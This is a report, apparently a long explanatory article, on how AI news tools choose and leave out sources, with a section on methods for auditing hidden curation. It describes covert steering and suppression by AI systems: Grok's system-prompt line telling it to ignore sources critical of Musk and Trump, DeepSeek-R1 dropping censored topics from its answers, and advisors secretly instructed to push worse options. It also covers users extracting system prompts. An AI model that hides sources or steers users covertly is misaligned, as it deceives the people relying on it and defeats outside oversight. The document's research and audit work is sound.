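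A larger comparison by two marketing-software companies, OtterlyAI and PressRanger, covered 129.3 million links from June 2026. ChatGPT linked to each cited news page from an OpenAI partner an average of 10.2 times, compared with 6.9 times for pages from other publishers, a difference of 48 percent. The companies concluded that OpenAI rewards its partners, but pages from those partners also got 46 percent more links across all seven tools in the study. That figure apparently includes ChatGPT, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the partners' advantage is unrelated to OpenAI's payments. A better test would compare the same outlets before and after they sign with OpenAI, using other tools as a control.

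Deals can still affect which outlets a tool can use. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found news sites that blocked the popular AI crawlers except the one run by a company with a license. Press Gazette reports that the deals go mostly to large English-language publishers, while small, independent and non-English outlets are largely shut out.

### What the search finds

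Even without blocks and payments, two tools can search for the same event and find different pages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots from four companies in February 2026, using 2,100 questions about BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots answered the same questions at the same time, but each relied on a noticeably different set of sources. Failing to find the right page caused more than 70 percent of their errors. When they found it, they nearly always extracted the right answer. Because the questions came from BBC stories, companies with better access to the BBC had an advantage.

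The model's preferences take effect after the search, when it chooses which pages to use. Audits of links can't easily isolate this step, because links show only what the tool cited, not everything it found. For this reason, *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed links as a complete record. If ChatGPT rarely cites *The Telegraph*, the search may have missed its articles, or the model may have received them and used something else.

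Live tools also don't always show the same lean as models in label-swap tests. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models with web search for the latest articles on 24 topics in May 2025, and compared the outlets with those in Google News. GPT-4o Mini linked to more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet linked to slightly more, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned modestly to the left. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, most of the larger models had favored left-leaning and centrist outlet names. The two studies used different models, and Google News may itself lean one way, but the contrast is a reason not to predict a product's links from a laboratory test.

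### How concentrated are the sources?

The media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, compared IPPR's results with older ways of getting news. He used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a common measure of market concentration. It squares each outlet's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each outlet's percentage share. Ten outlets with equal shares score 1,000, a monopoly scores 10,000, and a market counts as highly concentrated at around 2,000. The BBC's 41 percent of news links in AI Overviews contributes 1,681 points by itself. The *Guardian* adds 1,369 points in Gemini and 729 in ChatGPT, and the BBC adds 961 in Perplexity.

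Nielsen calculated the index from each AI tool's ten most-cited outlets and compared it with 2017 British figures for news websites visited directly, search engines, aggregators, social media, television and print. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these. He also cited a French study that used a somewhat different method and arrived at about 2,000.

Nielsen acknowledged that the figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the 2017 data came from tracking what people did, while the AI figures came from test queries. The index also describes a whole market, not what one person sees. Someone who reads only *The Sun* gets all their news from one outlet, even if the newspaper market has a low score. A chatbot that links to several outlets in each answer could widen that person's reading while making the market more concentrated.

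Zhou and colleagues avoid the first problem by using same-year estimates of real visits for AI tools and search engines. In 2025, the concentration index was 57 for ordinary search and ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, making the AI tools three to eight times as concentrated as search. These scores are much lower than Nielsen's because they cover thousands of sites, including scientific journals and foundations, and queries on every subject.

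Blocks by publishers explain only a small part of this for Perplexity. As publishers withdrew, the sites still open to it became only modestly more concentrated, but the concentration index for its referrals rose from about 260 when Perplexity launched to about 590 at the end of 2025. Most of the increase must come from which links Perplexity chooses, which ones its users click, or both.

Minici and colleagues counted the links each service returned, so users' clicks couldn't affect the result. GPT-4o Mini returned 1,657 links to 127 sites, while Google News returned 1,677 links to 291. More links in an answer don't necessarily mean a wider range of outlets. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four tools with 712 queries on politics, health and the environment. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer, about twice as many as Gemini, but it spread its links across websites least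 evenly of the four.

Concentrating visits on a few large outlets may help readers who want a reliable account of a big event. According to Zhou and colleagues, the sites that AI tools sent people to had average ratings between 1.68 and 2.18 on a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 10 (least accurate), compared with 2.50 for search. The drawback is greater for events that only small outlets cover. Newspapers received 23.6 percent of the visits from search but only 6 to 13 percent of those from AI tools.

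### Australian readers and American links

The outlets a tool cites most may also be outside the user's country. The University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026) summarizes research by Timothy Koskie, who collected 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot wrote for a user in Australia. Only about a fifth linked to Australian media, and more than half of the most-cited websites were American. For three of the seven prompts, no Australian source appeared. The Australian outlets that did appear were mostly a few dominant ones.

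*AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds* (Birmingham, 2026) describes research from 2024, and Copilot has changed since then. The prompts were also about global subjects, such as the top world stories or the week's medical news. An Australian who asks about a war in Europe might reasonably get a link to Reuters. It's hard to tell how much of the gap came from Copilot without an ordinary search engine's results for the same prompts. Kerche and colleagues made that comparison in Latin America and found a gap for local users.

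Copilot had suggested all seven prompts in Koskie's study, and its suggestions were mostly about health, science and politics. A user who clicks on one lets Copilot choose the subject before any search begins. Koskie also found that the summaries rarely mentioned Australia's regions, so a reader there could follow Copilot's suggestions every day and learn little about nearby events.

In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an agreement that lets Copilot use articles from *The Sydney Morning Herald*, *The Age* and other papers owned by Nine, including text behind paywalls. Copilot will show headlines, extracts and summaries with links to the papers. Repeating Koskie's prompts now would roughly show how much paid access changes the sources Copilot uses, although other updates to Copilot could also affect the results. Nine is one of Australia's biggest media companies, so the share of Australian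 links could rise considerably without benefiting independent papers in country towns.

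## How much does control over selection change what people think about?

Suppose a model that prepares morning briefings never mentions that a government has cut the number of dam inspectors. People who rely on the briefings may not learn of the cut. If the model ignores dams for a year, they may also come to believe that dam safety is a minor issue and that the government has looked after the dams well. Selection can therefore affect what people know about, what they think is important and what they believe. An experiment that finds one of these effects doesn't establish the others. Most experiments so far have also added or moved stories instead of hiding them.

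### Eighteen minutes about defense

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested agenda-setting directly by altering newscasts. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to Yale University on several days in a row to watch what they thought was the previous evening's network newscast. The researchers had removed some stories and inserted older ones about a chosen problem. At the start and end of the week, viewers rated the importance of eight national problems.

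In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 viewers saw about 18 minutes of stories on weaknesses in American defense over four days. Defense rose from sixth to second place in their ratings, while its position hardly changed among the 15 viewers who saw no such stories. In the second experiment, defense rose from sixth to fourth among viewers of defense stories, and pollution from fifth to second among viewers of pollution stories. Stories about inflation had no detectable effect, but viewers had already given inflation an average of 18.5 points out of 20.

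These groups were tiny, and the researchers assigned whole sessions of five to ten people to a version of the news. People in a session sometimes chatted as they watched, so their answers weren't fully independent. The same pattern appeared for two different problems, which makes a fluke less likely, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The second experiment also included a small test of omission, because viewers who saw stories on one of the three problems saw none on the other two. Four days of emphasis made a problem seem more important, but defense and pollution kept their ranks among viewers who saw nothing about them in that time. Longer omissions could have more effect. Iyengar and colleagues cite research by MacKuen in which public concern about Vietnam, crime and other problems closely followed national coverage over two decades.

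Emphasis also affected how viewers judged the president, an effect known as priming. Among people who saw defense stories in the second experiment, ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defense correlated at 0.88 with ratings of his overall performance, compared with 0.53 among the others. The viewers apparently gave defense more weight because it was on their minds. The results were less consistent in the first experiment, where defense stories weakened the link between Carter's record on defense and his perceived competence.

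Viewers who remembered more of the stories didn't become more concerned about the problem, so learning more facts doesn't seem to explain why viewers rated it as more important. The more they mentally objected to the stories, the less their ratings rose (a correlation of −0.40), and people who knew a lot about politics objected most. Objecting gives less protection against omission, because people can't object to a story they haven't seen.

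### Three articles from small outlets

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, tested selection outside the laboratory. They persuaded news outlets, most of them small, to take part in 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. For each experiment, two to five outlets prepared articles on one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or water. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and picked one at random for the articles to appear. They then compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

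On average, about three extra articles led to 13,166 extra posts over the week. That equals 62.7 percent of the posts on an ordinary day, or 10.4 percent of the week's total. The increase was 19.4 percent on the first day and had faded by the sixth. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and for men and women.

Judging by the weeks without the articles, thousands of posts go unwritten when outlets leave a subject out. A news service that drops exclusives from small outlets could prevent a public discussion in the same way, and nobody would know it might have happened. The researchers mostly picked quiet weeks, so the effect may be smaller in busy ones.

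The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the position the articles took. Some people may have changed their minds, or people who already agreed may have become more willing to post. The experiment measured what people discussed in public, which is related to but not the same as what they consider important.

### When a program reorders the feed

A language model can now change the selection separately for each reader. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans, as reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model. The model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party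 and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than a comparison group, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with three years or more of the long-term trend in American partisan feeling, though the equivalent is that long partly because the trend is slow. Reducing the flagged posts also made people less angry and sad while they were scrolling, but the difference was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

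The extension pushed posts down the feed without deleting them. People could still reach them by scrolling far enough, but exposure to such posts fell by 91 percent. Across all groups, including those whose feeds stayed the same, 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience. So a model can hide most of a category of posts just by ranking them low, and many readers won't notice.

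The effect didn't obviously grow with time. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five other ways of changing feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. All five used language models to find or rank posts. On average, they narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and how they felt about the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

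One of the five methods added posts from 95 news outlets, chosen to match each person's interests. Across all five groups combined, Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge. A gain in the one group that got extra news might not show up in the combined result, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people learn whatever a feed shows them.

Neither experiment reported whether people's priorities changed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, using X's own feed in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, then asked them to rank policy areas. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, issues Republicans emphasize, such as inflation, immigration and crime, made up 37.8 percent of priorities for those who stayed on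 it and 42.5 percent for those who switched to the algorithm.

The switch also made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, but it had no detectable effect on which party they supported. Views on current issues may change faster than party loyalty. The feed contained arguments as well as topics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more posts about immigration from the effect of reading conservative opinions about it.

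Turning the algorithm off didn't have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in the chronological feed. Correcting a skewed ranking may therefore leave some of its effects in place, at least if people chose new sources while it was in use.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Anyone who controls a chatbot could also have it argue for a position without telling users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single,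 openly persuasive conversation.

| | Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | Change in support for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The large effect of open persuasion fits earlier research. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that leading models changed people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli found no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. The covert experiment suggests that one reason is that people rarely use a chatbot to have their politics changed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

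This is good evidence that a chatbot couldn't quietly talk millions of people out of their views on a familiar policy, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of leaving news out. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, whereas omission works best on events the user never thinks to mention. The experiment measured support for a policy, so it doesn't show whether people overlooked an event or considered an issue less important. Users can also avoid debating a chatbot, but if they ask it for the day's news, it has to select what to tell them.

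Selection can also affect beliefs without any intent to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. When the AI could give relevant facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when it tried to persuade. When it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell much less. The facts in these conversations contradicted the theory, so a one-sided choice of facts might also increase belief in a conspiracy theory, but the experiment didn't test that.

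Hidden steering can have a large effect when people don't already have a firm opinion. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisors had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisors increased the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 percent of participants still called them helpful.

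An unfamiliar foreign election may be more like the fitness tracker than like a tax policy the reader has had a view on for years. But the advisors recommended something, and people answered soon afterward. No published experiment seems to have tested the more relevant case, an AI briefing that leaves out a subject for weeks. Researchers could give two groups the same daily briefing, except that one group's version omits all stories about one issue, and later ask both groups what had happened, which issues mattered and how well the government had done. They would also need to record what other news the participants saw.

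### One selection for millions

The harm from a skewed selection depends on how many people receive it. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 3% or 4% of respondents got the latest news from a chatbot each week. If all of them used the same skewed chatbot and it changed their priorities by 4.7 points, as X's algorithm did, the public average would move by less than 0.2 points. If it reached half the public, the average would move by about 2.4 points.

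A skew shared by all news sources also changes average public concern more than skews of the same size that differ in direction between outlets. Suppose 20 newspapers with equal audiences each overplay or underplay crime at random, raising or lowering their own readers' concern by 2 points. Most of these changes cancel out, so average concern across all readers typically changes by 2/√20, or about 0.45 points. If everyone instead gets the news from one model that overplays crime to the same degree, average concern rises by the full 2 points. The difference is smaller in practice because real newspapers influence each other, but different models also share preferences.

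A tool that reduces bias overall can still lean consistently one way on a particular subject. According to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), AI browsers turned 14 percent of neutral articles on gender and diversity into left-leaning summaries and 3 percent into right-leaning ones. Someone who reads a few summaries would hardly notice the difference, but it could be substantial across millions of them.

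People can sometimes detect a skewed selection of news by comparing it with other sources. Iyengar and colleagues told their viewers not to watch the network news at home, because anyone who compared the two versions might have discovered the changes. Newspaper readers can see a rival's front page at a newsstand, but people who get a private briefing have nothing obvious to compare it with, and a neighbor's briefing may differ for legitimate reasons. For now, most people who use chatbots for news also have other sources, so they would probably hear about a war that the chatbot left out. They are less likely to hear about an omitted council decision, particularly in a town without a newspaper.

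Readers may also be less critical of a machine's choices. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI couldn't truly hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Thinking a position is fixed doesn't necessarily mean thinking it's neutral, but either belief makes arguing seem pointless, and in New Haven the people who argued with the news changed their priorities least.

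Warnings might make readers more critical, though the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded on British policy issues when they knew a chatbot was meant to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, a similar warning didn't detectably weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs. An operator also can't warn readers about a skew it hasn't noticed.

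Outsiders have reasons to create such a skew. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that American political campaigns are learning how to shape what chatbots tell voters. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to stand for office, said that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say. Haines may be overestimating their influence, but a trick that works on one popular model could reach all of its users, whereas a campaign that wants favorable coverage in twenty newspapers has to win over twenty editors.

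## How can hidden curation choices be detected?

In February 2025, days after the release of Grok 3, a user asked the chatbot who the "biggest disinformation spreader" on X was and demanded to see its instructions, Al-Sibai reports in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*. The system prompt included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat credited screenshots of the line to a user, @lefthanddraft. Musk owned both X and xAI (now called SpaceXAI), the company behind Grok.

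An instruction like this shrinks the pool of candidate sources. Grok could still have given a fluent answer with links, and readers would have had no sign that some sources were missing. But the instruction may not have worked very well. In a February 23 transcript on etn.se, Grok's visible reasoning includes the instruction, yet its draft answer begins with "Elon Musk." So finding an instruction doesn't show how much it changed the answers.

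Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the line was real, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025). He said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out. His confirmation matters because a chatbot can report instructions it never received. Outsiders couldn't check the rest of his account, such as who made the change and why.

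Babuschkin also argued that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt. He had a point, since a company that hid its prompt could have kept such a line for much longer. But users found this line because somebody asked about the subject it covered. If it had told Grok to ignore reports on dam inspections, probably nobody would have asked about them and found it.

### Has xAI published its prompts since?

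In May 2025 somebody altered Grok's prompt again, and the chatbot started bringing up "white genocide" without being asked about it. NDTV reported that xAI called the change unauthorized and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process.

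xAI did publish them, and the public could follow some later changes. In early July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. A week later, xAI acknowledged that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own. The company added a line against this, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could link to the exact change.

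In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the published prompt history was also missing a line that xAI partly blamed for a series of antisemitic answers that month. The line was about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged it to publish every new prompt automatically.

As of September 2026, SpaceXAI had last changed its public collection of Grok prompts on November 18, 2025, although it had updated the code for X's feed on September 10, 2026. Ten months is a long time for a prompt to stay the same. By comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) shows two updates to the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 between summer and November 2025. Grok's public prompts may therefore be out of date, but outsiders can't tell whether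 they are.

The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, looked at eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading models. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and apps but not products that other companies build on Claude, and they leave out some tool descriptions.

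### What Chinese models leave out

Outsiders can also find omissions without seeing any instructions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question in up to 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages it had blocked.

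When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

A refusal at least shows users that something is missing, but other answers gave no such warning. One Chinese model's answer about internet censorship included the claim that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers contained none of the key facts, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8 percent.

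Weaker technology could explain some of the failures, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on those. Switching from Chinese to English made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, which suggests that Chinese-language training text isn't the whole explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu consider government regulation a likely cause but stress that their comparison can't prove it.

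Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions in a single model, DeepSeek-R1, by comparing the reasoning it shows with the answer that follows. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of articles censored in China. It refused or returned nothing for only 12. For another 72 topics, or 11 percent of the total, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none.

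None of the 20 unrelated comparison topics produced such an answer. That is a small comparison group, because a model that dropped the subject 11 percent of the time would still have about a 9 percent chance of never doing so in 20 topics. The pattern among the 646 is stronger evidence. The model dropped the subject most often on legal institutions, politics and history, and never on technology or the environment.

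Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and had it write the answer that the reasoning would lead one to expect. Words that often appeared in the expected answers but not the real ones included "transparency", "objective" and "dimension". The last two sound like part of planning how to approach a question, so some of the missing words may come from planning notes that R1 left out of its answer, not from facts it suppressed.

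These results may not hold for other Chinese models. In a test described in *R1dacted* (2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts on subjects that DeepSeek-R1 censors. Also, not every refusal is censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some apparent refusals came from models that didn't know the politician in question.

A comparison group helps separate censorship from general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. For ten models, the rate of help was less than 10 percentage points lower with these claims than with harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 refused many requests, but it helped more often with the claims about China (83 percent) than with the harmless ones (70 percent). Someone who tested only the claims about China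 could have mistaken its 17 percent refusal rate for censorship.

Counting refusals may also become less useful. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes how models that interpret images are shifting from refusing to answer toward answering with a different emphasis. A user who gets a full reply has less reason to look elsewhere.

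### Why omission is harder to find than error

Checking the sentences in an answer can reveal errors but not omissions. To find omissions, an auditor has to know what the answer could have included, which requires the candidate pool or a substitute for it.

Even with the full source, detecting an omission is difficult. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, changed one fact in a source and measured how much less probable a fixed summary became. Suppose a report states that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. The researchers change this to "two thirds" and have a language model calculate the probability of the same summary after each version:

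Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log probability of the summary's fragments, and Δ is the drop in ℓ. A small Δ suggests an omission. With invented numbers, ℓ might fall from −1.2 to −1.5 if the summary mentions three quarters, so Δ is 0.3, but only to −1.21 if the summary leaves the schools out, so Δ is 0.01.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, each with one summary that included a particular fact and one that left it out. They compared the omission scores of a random summary of each kind. When the method averaged over several replacement facts, the summary missing its fact scored higher 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts reached 64 percent. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities, and after an adjustment for this, the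 simpler version with one replacement reached only 59 to 62 percent. Somebody also has to choose the fact to check, so the method can't find an omission that nobody suspects.

Researchers who study bias in ordinary news have the same difficulty because, like Galtung and Ruge with their newspaper cuttings, they usually see only what journalists published. The political scientist Tim Groeling calls this the "unobserved population" problem. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* explains that Groeling found a case where the pool of possible stories is known, because American television networks commission their own polls on the president's popularity and then decide which results to put on the evening news.

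One study compared the networks' presidential approval polls from 1997 to 2008 with their broadcasts. CBS was 35 percent less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise. For George W. Bush, it was 33 percent more likely to report the drop. A Fox News program showed the opposite pattern for both presidents. The method worked because every poll could have been reported and all of them were the same kind of story. It can't show whether CBS neglected floods, because no network commissions a complete list of floods to compare with its coverage.

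The pool of stories a chatbot chooses from is harder to reconstruct, since its search system may find different pages for each question. Auditors can instead use archived front pages or a service such as *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which uses language models to label major publishers' top stories every day. Qiu and colleagues used a list of censored articles, which is good for testing known sensitivities but poor for discovering new ones.

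### Six ways to look

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a label | Whether one attribute changes the choice | Attributes that nobody thought to swap |
| Repeating a query over days | How often an event appears | Why it is absent |
| Comparing with a reference list | Events that others selected and the model didn't | Events that the others also overlooked |
| Using accounts that differ in one trait | Whether that trait changes the selection | The effect of a real user's long history |
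| Reading published prompts and code | Rules that the company wrote down | Habits from training, and unpublished changes |
| Inspecting company logs | Which items the system had and which it dropped | Anything the company didn't record or later altered |

Label swaps give the clearest evidence of cause because everything else stays the same. Long and colleagues used them for race, and Khan and colleagues used them for outlets' names. But in both experiments the researchers supplied the candidates, so the tests did not cover search. If a chatbot's search never finds the local paper, the chatbot will leave it out even if its model chooses fairly among the results.

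### How many cases does a label swap need?

Suppose a model picks 25 percent of the cases with one label and 20 percent of those with another. In a small test, such a gap could easily be luck. The usual formula for the number of cases per label is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.20:

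n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

That is about 109 lists with ten cases of each label. Detecting a gap of 30 percent against 20 percent would take only about 290 cases per label, so a modest audit can reveal a large bias but can't rule out a small one.

The formula assumes that every choice is independent, but choices within a list are not. If the model has four or five places to fill, giving one to a case leaves fewer for the others. The model may also tend to pick similar cases together. In the extreme, it might fill each list with cases that all have the same label, choosing the first label for 56 percent of the lists and the second for 44 percent. The overall rates would still be 25 and 20 percent, but each list would provide only one independent observation, so the auditor would need roughly 630 lists instead of 109.

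Real models are probably nowhere near that extreme. Still, an auditor should calculate the difference between the labels for each list and judge the result by how much these differences vary from list to list. A short trial run gives a first estimate of that variation. The number of attributes tested also matters, because an auditor who tests 20 attributes that have no effect should expect one false alarm at the 5 percent level.

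### Asking again, and asking as somebody else

A single answer that leaves out an event is weak evidence of a curation choice. Even a chatbot that mentions the event half the time will omit it from five answers in a row about 3 percent of the time. If the event is missing from 30 independent answers, an auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the chatbot mentions it less than 10 percent of the time. Thirty answers collected within one hour may draw on the same search results, though, so the auditor should spread the questions over several days.

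*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots over 14 days, running them all at the same time each day so that none had a later version of the web than the others. The study tested facts rather than omissions, but an audit of omissions could use the same schedule. It could also check whether the search or the model was the likelier cause of an omission. If a chatbot leaves out a dam failure, for example, the auditor can paste in a report of the failure alongside the day's other stories and ask again. If the event now appears, the search probably missed it; if it is still absent, the model more likely left it out.

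A reference list shows which events to look for, but the result can depend on which list is used. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), 14.5 percent of the news sources that OpenAI's search models cited leaned left and 0.3 percent leaned right. These percentages don't show how many right-leaning reports were available, so they can't establish how biased the models were. Minici and colleagues compared GPT-4o Mini with Google News and found that the model linked to more right-leaning outlets than Google News did. A model can link to more of these outlets than Google News does and still cite few of them overall.

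Results on diversity also conflict. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that AI search engines returned a wider range of websites than traditional ones. Kerche and colleagues found a narrower range of news sources for events in Latin America. The two studies counted different things for different queries, so neither refutes the other. An auditor who chose the standard for diversity after seeing the results could probably support either conclusion, which is a good reason to choose it beforehand.

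Even a well-chosen standard of comparison doesn't explain why a gap exists. The IPPR audit found that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, but understanding why required knowing that the BBC blocked crawlers.

To test personalization, an auditor can open two new accounts that differ in one trait, such as location or stated politics, and ask both for the news at the same time. A third account, identical to the first, shows how much the answers vary by chance. If the identical accounts share six stories out of ten on average and the accounts that differ in the trait share five, the trait explains roughly one of the five stories that differ.

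Language is an easy trait to change. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Both models are American, so a Chinese developer can't be the cause. But changing the language also changes which training text the model draws on and, in a product with web search, which pages it finds.

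### Prompts, code and logs

Published prompts can reveal an intention that would take months of testing to infer. A reader could see the intention in the February 2025 prompt within a few seconds. An auditor with access to the model could then measure the effect by running the same questions with and without the suspicious line. This test wouldn't reveal preferences the model learned in training, and it would prove little about the product if the published prompt weren't the one in use.

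Asking the chatbot to show its prompt is less reliable, because models are poor at describing how they work. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, for its system prompt and got a message that Grok was unable to show it. The user asked whether this was because the prompt told Grok not to reveal it, and Grok answered "Yes." Willison later added that the failure might have come from the way the website displayed certain characters. He also thought another user's screenshot, which seemed to show the Heavy version's prompt, might show the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

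Leading questions make a model's answers about its own curation less reliable. In the 14-day test of chatbots, the most vulnerable model accepted invented facts in 64 percent of the questions that contained them. An auditor who asks "Why are you hiding the rail strike?" may get an admission even if there was no strike.

A news service's logs could settle many of these questions. A good log would list every item the search returned, its score, the versions of the model and prompt, and, if the system dropped it, the reason. But logs can be wrong, and outsiders seldom see them. Whether outsiders have a legal right to see them depends on the country.

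*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from a public log and how far they should trust it. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. A language model writes the articles and decides whether to accept readers' corrections, and each article has a log of suggestions and decisions. DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been pending for more than six weeks.

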